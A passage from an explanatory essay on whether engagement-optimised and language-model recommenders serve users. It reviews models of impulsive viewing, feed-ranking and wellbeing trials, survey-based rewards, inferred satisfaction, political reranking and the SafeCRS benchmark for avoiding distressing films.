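where $r_b$ is what she gets from the documentary and $r_a$ what she gets from the gossip. If these are 10 and 5, she has to look more than 2 recommendations ahead. If they are 10 and 9, she has to look more than 10 ahead. A less patient user accepts the gossip every time, and her log then looks like that of someone who prefers it. The required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when she loses least by giving in, so a long horizon doesn't necessarily mean serious harm.

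Shirali finds that even a slightly costly signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the horizon. With a cost of $c$ and average viewing times $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{r_b - r_a\,\ell_b/\ell_a + c}{r_b - r_a}.$$

For rewards of 10 and 9 and a cost of 0.25, the threshold drops from 10 to 8 when gossip keeps her watching four times as long as a documentary does. It would drop to about 3 if gossip kept her watching only 25% longer, so the button helps least with the most tempting material.

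The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. In practice, according to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms find that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following. They also cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide "like" counts, which 0.72% of people turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default. The option was the same in both cases, so neither figure reliably measures how many people wanted it.

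### Asking people about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared what an engagement algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

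People rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) above the chronological ones, a difference that would move an average tweet from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD below the chronological ones. The algorithm's selections expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

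Twitter's ranking therefore did slightly better than chronological order at finding tweets people wanted, which gives the argument from prediction some support. But the improvement is tiny for a system that substantially increases how much people use the service.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but the share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents hardly changed. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side, so what people say they want can also be biased.

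The study has several limitations. The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. The study tested Twitter's algorithm, which predicted likes, replies and similar reactions, and did not test a language model as a recommender.

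### Trials that measured wellbeing

People can approve of a tweet without being better off for using Twitter. To measure the effect on their wellbeing, researchers have to change what people use and then ask them how they are. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises two trials in which people left Facebook. Leaving for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. Leaving before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD.

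Those participants had been choosing to use Facebook, yet on average they felt slightly better without it. This is evidence against treating use as proof of benefit. It is weaker evidence about the effects of recommendation, because deactivating an account also cuts people off from friends' posts and groups.

Changes to ranking alone seem to affect wellbeing even less. Cunningham and colleagues put the usual effect below 0.05 SD after one to six months. In a 2018 survey of 100,000 people, Facebook found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had been switched to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" and a group that had gone without it for six months.

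In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave participants either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which used language-model classifiers to pick out posts with qualities the researchers considered constructive or informative.

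The new rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The experience figure combines all three platforms, so it doesn't show whether X users had a worse experience while spending more time there, which would be evidence against using engagement as a guide to welfare. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones.

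Effects on mood may also be too brief for later surveys to detect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that used a language model to rerank X feeds in real time. The experiment included 1,256 US users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. People who saw less hostile content reported less anger and sadness while using X, but ScienceBlog reports that later surveys away from the platform showed no such effect.

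These trials give no sign that the engagement rankings they replaced did large, measurable harm to the average user's wellbeing. They don't show that the rankings did much good either. A small average effect could also include a large effect on a few users, since a 1% change for everyone and a 10% change for a tenth of users produce the same average.

### The case for engagement

Return visits over several months are better evidence of value than minutes in a session. In the Kleinberg model, users with good alternatives leave first when a feed gets worse. A company would then have fewer visitors, even if those who stayed had longer sessions.

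Two experiments in the Cunningham review support this. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality filters for a random group of users. Most measures of their activity were higher after a month, but overall activity was lower after two years. In both cases, a company that cared only about engagement would have chosen the higher-quality feed if it had waited long enough.

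Even so, a return visit shows only that the service was better than the person's alternatives. With the values used for the short reviews, Ines would keep opening the feed as it became more moreish, until $p$ reached 0.83. At that point, her sessions would average 10 videos and her net benefit would be zero. A company that wanted the longest sessions she would tolerate would choose this value of $p$. People may also come back out of habit, or because a service has changed their tastes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 in which switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

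Surveys have serious weaknesses too. They reach few users, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. On five-point scales, people rarely give anything below a 4. Wording also strongly affects the answers. The review notes that a company could try different versions of an innocuous question until one justified a controversial change it already wanted.

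Outsiders can also be wrong about what is good for users. In a six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested an extension that hid toxic posts. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect. The researchers had thought the effect could go either way, but the usual case for moderating toxic posts assumes that people feel better without them.

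Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer that hiding hostile posts also cut people off from what those around them were discussing. Stray and colleagues cite earlier experimental evidence that toxic content increases engagement. If both findings are right, engagement was the better guide to mental health in this case, and hiding toxic posts to protect users would have made them feel worse.

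This result comes from one working paper with a modest sample. With a standard error of 0.05, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The much larger trial by Stray and colleagues found no change in wellbeing, although its rankings mostly moved, added or replaced posts rather than simply hiding toxic ones.

### What hit ratios and short A/B tests can show

None of these trials tested a language model fine-tuned on users' choices. The live tests of such models at JD and SK Telecom, described earlier, measured clicks or sales. Kuaishou's tests of OneRec, which isn't based on a language model, measured time spent in the app, interactions and return visits.

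*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to measuring satisfaction. Participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted to see. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. When people set their preferences through a structured form instead, the result was almost even, at 33% to 28%. These results suggest that describing preferences in conversation can improve a feed. But the study tested first impressions of a feed built from people's own words, and a model trained on clicks could give a different result.

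A hit ratio measures how well a model predicts recorded choices, regardless of why users made them. In the cliffhanger example, Ines watches nine videos in an average session, four of them after she has had enough. In a log of many such sessions, 44% of the test answers would be videos that the reflective Ines did not want to watch, compared with 5% for the short reviews. A model could score perfectly on either log, so the score would not show how many of the views were unwanted. Supervised fine-tuning would also train the model to reproduce the unwanted views as faithfully as the wanted ones.

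A week-long A/B test measures how a new version changes people's behavior during that week. This is valuable because it includes reactions to items no earlier system displayed. But the YouTube and Facebook examples show that even effects on a company's own metrics can reverse after a few months. And if viewing time rises, the test can't show whether people found more videos they wanted or took longer to stop watching.

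### A trial that could separate the two explanations

A streaming service could test both explanations by randomly dividing its users into four groups for six months. Two groups would get recommendations from a strong LLM-based predictor, and two from a weaker version of the same model trained on a tenth of the data. Within each pair, one group would see a short pause after every five videos, with a button to continue. All four groups would use the same catalogue and page design, and the model would not write descriptions, so it could not increase clicks through persuasion.

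The pauses come from a suggestion by Kleinberg and colleagues. A pause gives users a chance to reflect and stop. It should shorten sessions for people who are watching only on impulse and make little difference to those who still want to watch.

The day after a session, the service would ask a random sample of users how long they had meant to watch and whether they were glad they had watched particular videos. Every month, it would ask about sleep and mood. At the end, each person would try the other predictor for a month, then choose which to keep, and the service would honour that choice.

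| Measure | If better prediction serves users | If it only raises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first video the user is glad of | Shorter with the strong predictor | About the same |
| Total viewing time | Could rise or fall | Rises with the strong predictor |
| Share of viewing time the user is glad of | Higher with the strong predictor | The same or lower |
| Effect of pauses on viewing time | Similar for both predictors | Larger for the strong predictor |
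| Version kept after trying both | Mostly the strong predictor | No clear preference, or the weak one |

The result could well be mixed. The strong predictor might find better films but also keep people up later, and the service would then have to weigh the better films against the lost sleep. The weaker predictor might also recommend more popular or less varied films, so the researchers would need to measure those differences and check that they didn't explain the results.

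The trial would need about 6,300 completed surveys in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 SD with the usual 80% power, and about 39,000 to detect 0.02 SD. Many people will stop answering. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Paying a smaller random sample to keep answering would probably give better evidence than inviting everyone and hearing mainly from enthusiasts.

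Outsiders could run part of such a trial without a company's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) provides open-source software that changes feeds through a browser extension. But an extension can't change feeds in phone apps such as Kuaishou's, so testing the recommendations most people see there would require the company's cooperation.

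## Training for satisfaction, stated preferences and safety

A developer who doubts that clicks reflect users' interests can train or rank on something else. Some companies use answers to satisfaction surveys, and some let users say what they want to see. Researchers have also used language models to rank posts by political values and to avoid films that might distress a particular viewer. Of the tested systems described below, only SafeCRS, which recommends films and games, fine-tunes a language model. The others use conventional recommenders or prompt language models without fine-tuning them, so their results may not apply to recommenders built on fine-tuned language models.

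### Survey answers as a reward

YouTube asks people to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given. Its help pages list survey answers alongside watch history and "not interested" feedback, so the surveys supplement behavioural data.

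*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Google used survey answers on a large, unnamed platform. Users answered about 2% of surveys, which left one rating for every few thousand interactions. In more than two million rated interactions, people tended to give higher ratings to items they had watched or read more of, but ratings still varied widely among people who had finished the same share of an item.

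Their recommender has a second output that predicts the probability $p$ that a user would give an item four or five stars. It learns from real answers and then supplies predictions for every other interaction. For a single item, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{engagement}} \times \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p > 0.75, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Ines watches celebrity gossip for 10 minutes and a film essay for 6, and the engagement reward counts minutes. If $p$ is 0.6 for the gossip and 0.9 for the essay, multiplying by $p$ gives 6.0 and 5.4, so the gossip still gets the higher reward. The cut-off reduces the gossip's reward to 0 and leaves the essay's at 5.4. In live tests, multiplying by $p$ alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. With the cut-off added, unsatisfying engagement fell and satisfying engagement rose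 significantly.

In an A/B test lasting over a month, the new reward increased five-star answers by 0.48% and cut one- and two-star answers by 1.89%, compared with a reward based only on engagement. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, although neither was part of the reward. The main measure, "satisfied engagement", rose by 0.23%, but it relies on another model's predictions of survey answers, so the drops in dislikes and dismissals are more independent evidence that people were happier with what they saw. The effects may be small partly because the new reward trained only one of several systems that proposed items, and a separate ranker made the final choice.

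### Who answers, and whose answers count

People are more likely to answer a survey about something they liked. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by predicting each user's chance of answering and weighting each answer by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video. Half are enthusiasts, who answer 3% of surveys, and 80% of them are satisfied. The other half answer 1%, and 40% of them are satisfied. True satisfaction is 60%, but the survey yields 140 satisfied answers out of 200, or 70%. Dividing each group's satisfied answers by its response rate gives

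$$\frac{120}{0.03} + \frac{20}{0.01} = 6{,}000,$$

which is the correct 60% of viewers. The correction works here because satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If satisfied enthusiasts answer more often than dissatisfied ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes them beforehand, the estimate will still be too high.

In a live test, the correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was largest among people who rarely answer surveys, while those who answer most often had slightly more unsatisfying engagement.

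The prediction model can also score an item highly because the rater is generous, not because the item is good. In the 2025 experiments, user and context information predicted ratings as well as item information did. If Ines gives every film five stars, a model can predict her ratings without identifying which film she would like best. The cut-off could make this worse for strict raters, because if someone's predicted chance of giving four stars never exceeds 0.75, all their interactions earn zero reward and the recommender learns nothing from what they watch.

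Surveys can also ask about a specific problem. *USM* (2024) describes a feed that asks users whether they have seen sexual or otherwise inappropriate videos and uses a model of their answers in ranking. In A/B tests, this cut the rate at which people reported such videos by 1.44% to 3.9%.

### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most methods for dealing with scarce survey answers still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training. *MTRec* (2025) describes a system that uses no survey answers. It aims to infer from clicks and skips a "mental reward", meaning the private satisfaction a person gets from each action.

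The method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour, assumes that it maximises some reward, and works out what that reward could be. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the inferred total value of action $a$ in situation $s$, including everything that follows, and let $V(s')$ be the value of the next situation. The immediate reward is then

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. MTRec estimates a range of possible rewards for each action and adds a term to the recommender's training loss that favours items with a high average reward.

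The motivating example is a person who clicks on an attractive headline and then feels uncomfortable reading the article. The equation can get this case wrong. Suppose clicking on a misleading article and clicking on an honest one each have a total value of 2 for Ines. The rest of her session is worth 1 after the misleading article and 1.5 after the honest one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred satisfaction is 1.1 for the misleading article and 0.65 for the honest one. This would make sense if Ines had known what would follow, because she must then have enjoyed the misleading article enough to accept a worse session. But the headline fooled her, so the inference is backwards. Impulsive viewing causes a similar problem, since the method treats it as a choice that maximises satisfaction.

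The researchers acknowledge that they can hardly evaluate the inferred rewards directly, because nobody knows the true ones. As indirect evidence, they report that the average reward falls as a session goes on, which is consistent with fatigue. Many real actions also have a low inferred reward, which they interpret as a mismatch between what people did and what they wanted. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people maximise the inferred reward, and errors in the model could produce the same pattern.

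In a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform, adding the inferred reward to a conventional recommender trained on clicks increased viewing time by about 7%. The researchers took this as proof of better recommendations. The increase suggests that the inferred reward contains information about longer viewing that clicks don't provide, but a system that learned to recommend cliffhangers could produce the same result.

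### Following users' instructions

A user can also tell the recommender what to change. To teach a language model to follow a request such as "less science fiction", a developer can add the request to Ines's history and train the model to predict the next film she chose that wasn't science fiction. In preference training, a science-fiction film would be the rejected item. The model then learns that the same history should lead to different recommendations when the request changes.

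When a user asks for less of a genre, the simplest measure of compliance is how far that genre's share of the recommendations falls. If Ines asks for less science fiction and her list goes from six science-fiction films out of ten to two, the share has fallen by two-thirds. A list of ten cookery programmes would score even better, so the test also needs to check whether she likes the replacements. It should also run for some time, because a model that gives recent clicks too much weight may stop following her request if she clicks on two more science-fiction films next week.

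The interview-based feeds described earlier suggest that people can usefully say what they want, but participants were interviewed as part of a study, and fewer people may make that effort in ordinary use.

Evidence on older controls is mixed. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. But in a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the US, 44% didn't know the button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it.

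That is far more than the few percent of users who use most ranking controls, according to the platform staff in the Cunningham review. But the survey asked whether people had ever used the button, and it recruited them from a website for paid survey-takers. If few people use a control, a service can't rely on it to protect everyone, though it may still matter a great deal to those who do. Giving people what they ask for also doesn't guarantee a better feed in every respect. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the tweets people said they wanted still favoured their own political side.

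### Ranking by political values

A feed can affect people other than its users, for example by making users more hostile to their political opponents. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) tested feeds that moved down or removed posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes. Compared with an engagement-based feed, moving the posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them reduced it by 0.20. Moving them down didn't make people less satisfied with the feed. Putting warnings on the posts backfired among conservatives.

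Piccardi and colleagues then ran a field experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension sent posts to a language model, which checked them for content such as dislike of political opponents, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. For ten days, the extension moved posts with such content down for some users and up for others. The downranking and upranking parts of the experiment each had a control group that kept its usual ranking.

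People who saw fewer hostile posts came to feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. These changes are small, but they came from ten days of reordering posts on a single service. Participants apparently didn't notice, since the researchers could do no better than chance at predicting from their written comments whether their feed had changed. These participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform could make the same change without its users realising.

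### Reranking YouTube's suggestions

Language models can also strengthen political patterns without being instructed to. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, reranked YouTube's suggestions using the viewing histories of 97 US adults. Each test used ten videos a person had watched and 30 that YouTube suggested next. The researchers compared YouTube's own order with three alternatives. For the first, they ranked videos by how similar their text was to the history. For the second, they prompted a language model to match the history. For the third, they also prompted the model to broaden the range of views and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

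The table gives the probability that a video with the stated property ranks above one without it, so 0.5 means the ranking favours neither. The results cover only right-leaning histories, because the data contained too few left-leaning ones. The ranges cover GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, none of which the researchers fine-tuned.

| Ranking | Conspiratorial or extreme | On the person's main topics | Most like the next video watched |
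|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Text similarity | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Prompt to match the history | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Prompt with safeguards | 0.24 to 0.43 | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

When prompted to match a person's viewing history, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had already watched such content. These videos' rank-weighted share of the top five places rose from 20% to 35%. The similarity ranking, which doesn't follow instructions, favoured them even more, so the main cause seems to be matching people's histories closely, which any sufficiently accurate recommender might do. Both methods also favoured videos from the person's own political side.

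With all three models, the safeguards moved conspiratorial and extreme videos below the others. They removed most of the gain in relevance, but the resulting order was still at least as relevant as YouTube's. The range of political views in the top ten was not detectably wider than in YouTube's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly favour these videos even without the safeguards. In another experiment, Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly told it to favour partisan content, and it refused 590 of 600 requests. Its safety training may therefore also have affected the main result. If so, fine-tuning on viewing logs could remove this protection, since fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in other models.

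The labels are a weakness of the study. GPT-4o-mini decided which videos were conspiratorial or extreme. The two people who checked a sample disagreed with almost four in ten of its flags, and they agreed only moderately with each other. Some of the videos the safeguards moved down were therefore probably ordinary political commentary. Users also never saw the rerankings, so the study doesn't measure what they would have watched.

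### Avoiding distress for a particular viewer

A film that is harmless to most people can still upset a particular viewer. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a film about a woman fighting monsters, suitable for an eight-year-old who is afraid of guns. *Resident Evil* matches the plot, but *Coraline* is a much better choice.

To measure such failures, they built a benchmark called SafeRec from requests for films and games on Reddit. The film part uses 20 sensitivities, including gore, self-harm, harm to animals and the loss of a baby. Each film has severity ratings from 0 to 3 in five categories, such as violence and frightening scenes, taken from IMDb's parents' guide. With $s_i$ for the film's rating in category $i$ and $w_i$ for how much that category matters to the sensitivity, the risk is

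$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3 \sum_i w_i}.$$

For sensitivity to gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes 0.3. A film rated 2 on both has a risk of 2.6/3.9, or 0.67, just over the limit of 0.66. If volunteers on the site DoesTheDogDie have tagged the film with upsetting content that matches the sensitivity, the risk becomes 1 regardless of this score.

SafeCRS then trains a language model in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes lists of recommendations and software removes the risky films. The model learns by SFT to write a short explanation of what it left out, followed by the safe list.

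The second stage is a variant of GRPO with separate rewards for matching a Reddit suggestion, avoiding risky films and listing exactly ten titles. Matches are rare, so adding the rewards together first could let the other two drown them out. SafeCRS instead puts each reward on a common scale before adding them:

$$A = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_j)}{\text{std}(r_j)}.$$

The weights are 30 for matches and 0.1 for each of the others, so this stage mainly trains accuracy.

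| Model | Recall in top 10 | Risky films in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 0.138 | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 0.068 | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first stage | 0.106 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both stages | 0.111 | 1.2% |

The reported cut of "up to 96.5%" compares the final Llama model with GPT-5.2, which found more of the films people suggested. Almost all of Llama's own improvement in safety came from the first stage.

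Some of the other safety figures are inconsistent. For the smallest model, the paper reports that 0.11% of the films in the top five were risky, or about 0.006 per list. It also reports a second score of 0.32, which should be no higher than 0.006 because it counts the same films and gives less weight to those lower in the list.

### Who labelled the violations, and what inference reveals

The people who made the requests supplied none of the labels in SafeRec. IMDb's guide and volunteers on DoesTheDogDie described the films, and a games-industry ratings board described the games. A language model then assigned each person a sensitivity, and software added a matching sentence to the request. In one case, someone who had just watched *Manchester by the Sea* asked for more powerful films. The model inferred a sensitivity to how films portray mental illness, and the software added a request to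 avoid films that stigmatise it.

The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a recommender follows stated limits, rather than whether it can detect unstated ones. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover subtle or implicit concerns. SafeCRS was also trained on the same ratings used to evaluate it. A service with those ratings could use them to filter out risky films without training a model, although it would still need to know the user's sensitivities.

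Human raters checked a sample of 50 cases. They judged that the inferred sensitivity fitted the user 93.3% of the time, but that the Reddit suggestions left after filtering respected the added limit only 74% of the time. In 150 lists from two SafeCRS models, they found that fewer than 0.5% of recommendations broke the limit. They didn't rate GPT-5.2's lists, so there is no human measurement of the 96.5% cut.

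Inferring users' sensitivities also puts their privacy at risk. A label such as "self-harm and suicide sensitive" is close to a health record, and the user may never have disclosed anything of the kind. SafeCRS writes the sensitivity into its explanation, so anyone who can read the conversation or the service's logs could see it. If the service stores labels, a wrong one could also affect later conversations. Asking users to choose from a list of things to avoid would surprise them less, and the service could keep their choices on their own devices. People who don't want to name a trauma would get less protection, but they would have made that decision themselves.

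### Choosing between the targets

Each target depends on someone's judgement, and each can fail in its own way.

| Target | Quality of the signal | Cost in engagement | How it could be gamed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Direct, but scarce and mostly predicted | Not reported separately | Creators ask for high ratings | Users who answer, and the company that sets the cut-off |
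| Satisfaction inferred by MTRec | No direct check | None seen, as viewing time rose | Videos that prolong viewing | Researchers, through their assumption about motives |
| Requests in words | Clear about topics, vague about amounts | Depends on the request | A service complies in form but offers poor replacements | The user, if the service complies |
| Political values | Depends on disputed labels | Small and mixed in the trial by Stray and colleagues | Authors reword hostile posts | Researchers or the platform |
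| Personal safety limits | Good for well-documented films, weaker for inferred traits | No live test | People add false content tags | Content raters, and whoever identifies the sensitivity |

Users have the strongest claim to decide what they see when the consequences fall mainly on them. Ines should be able to watch frightening films even if a model predicts that they will upset her. But she can't decide alone how much hostility towards other people a feed should promote, because those people have an interest too. That doesn't justify a platform deciding alone and in secret, especially when users can't tell that it has changed their feed.

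How a service combines a new target with engagement can matter as much as the target itself. Suppose a service ranks videos by how long it expects a user to watch them, and Ines asks for no more gossip. If it expects her to watch a gossip video for 20 minutes and a documentary for 5, halving gossip's score still leaves the gossip video ahead, 10 to 5. Removing gossip before ranking would honour her request regardless of expected watch time.
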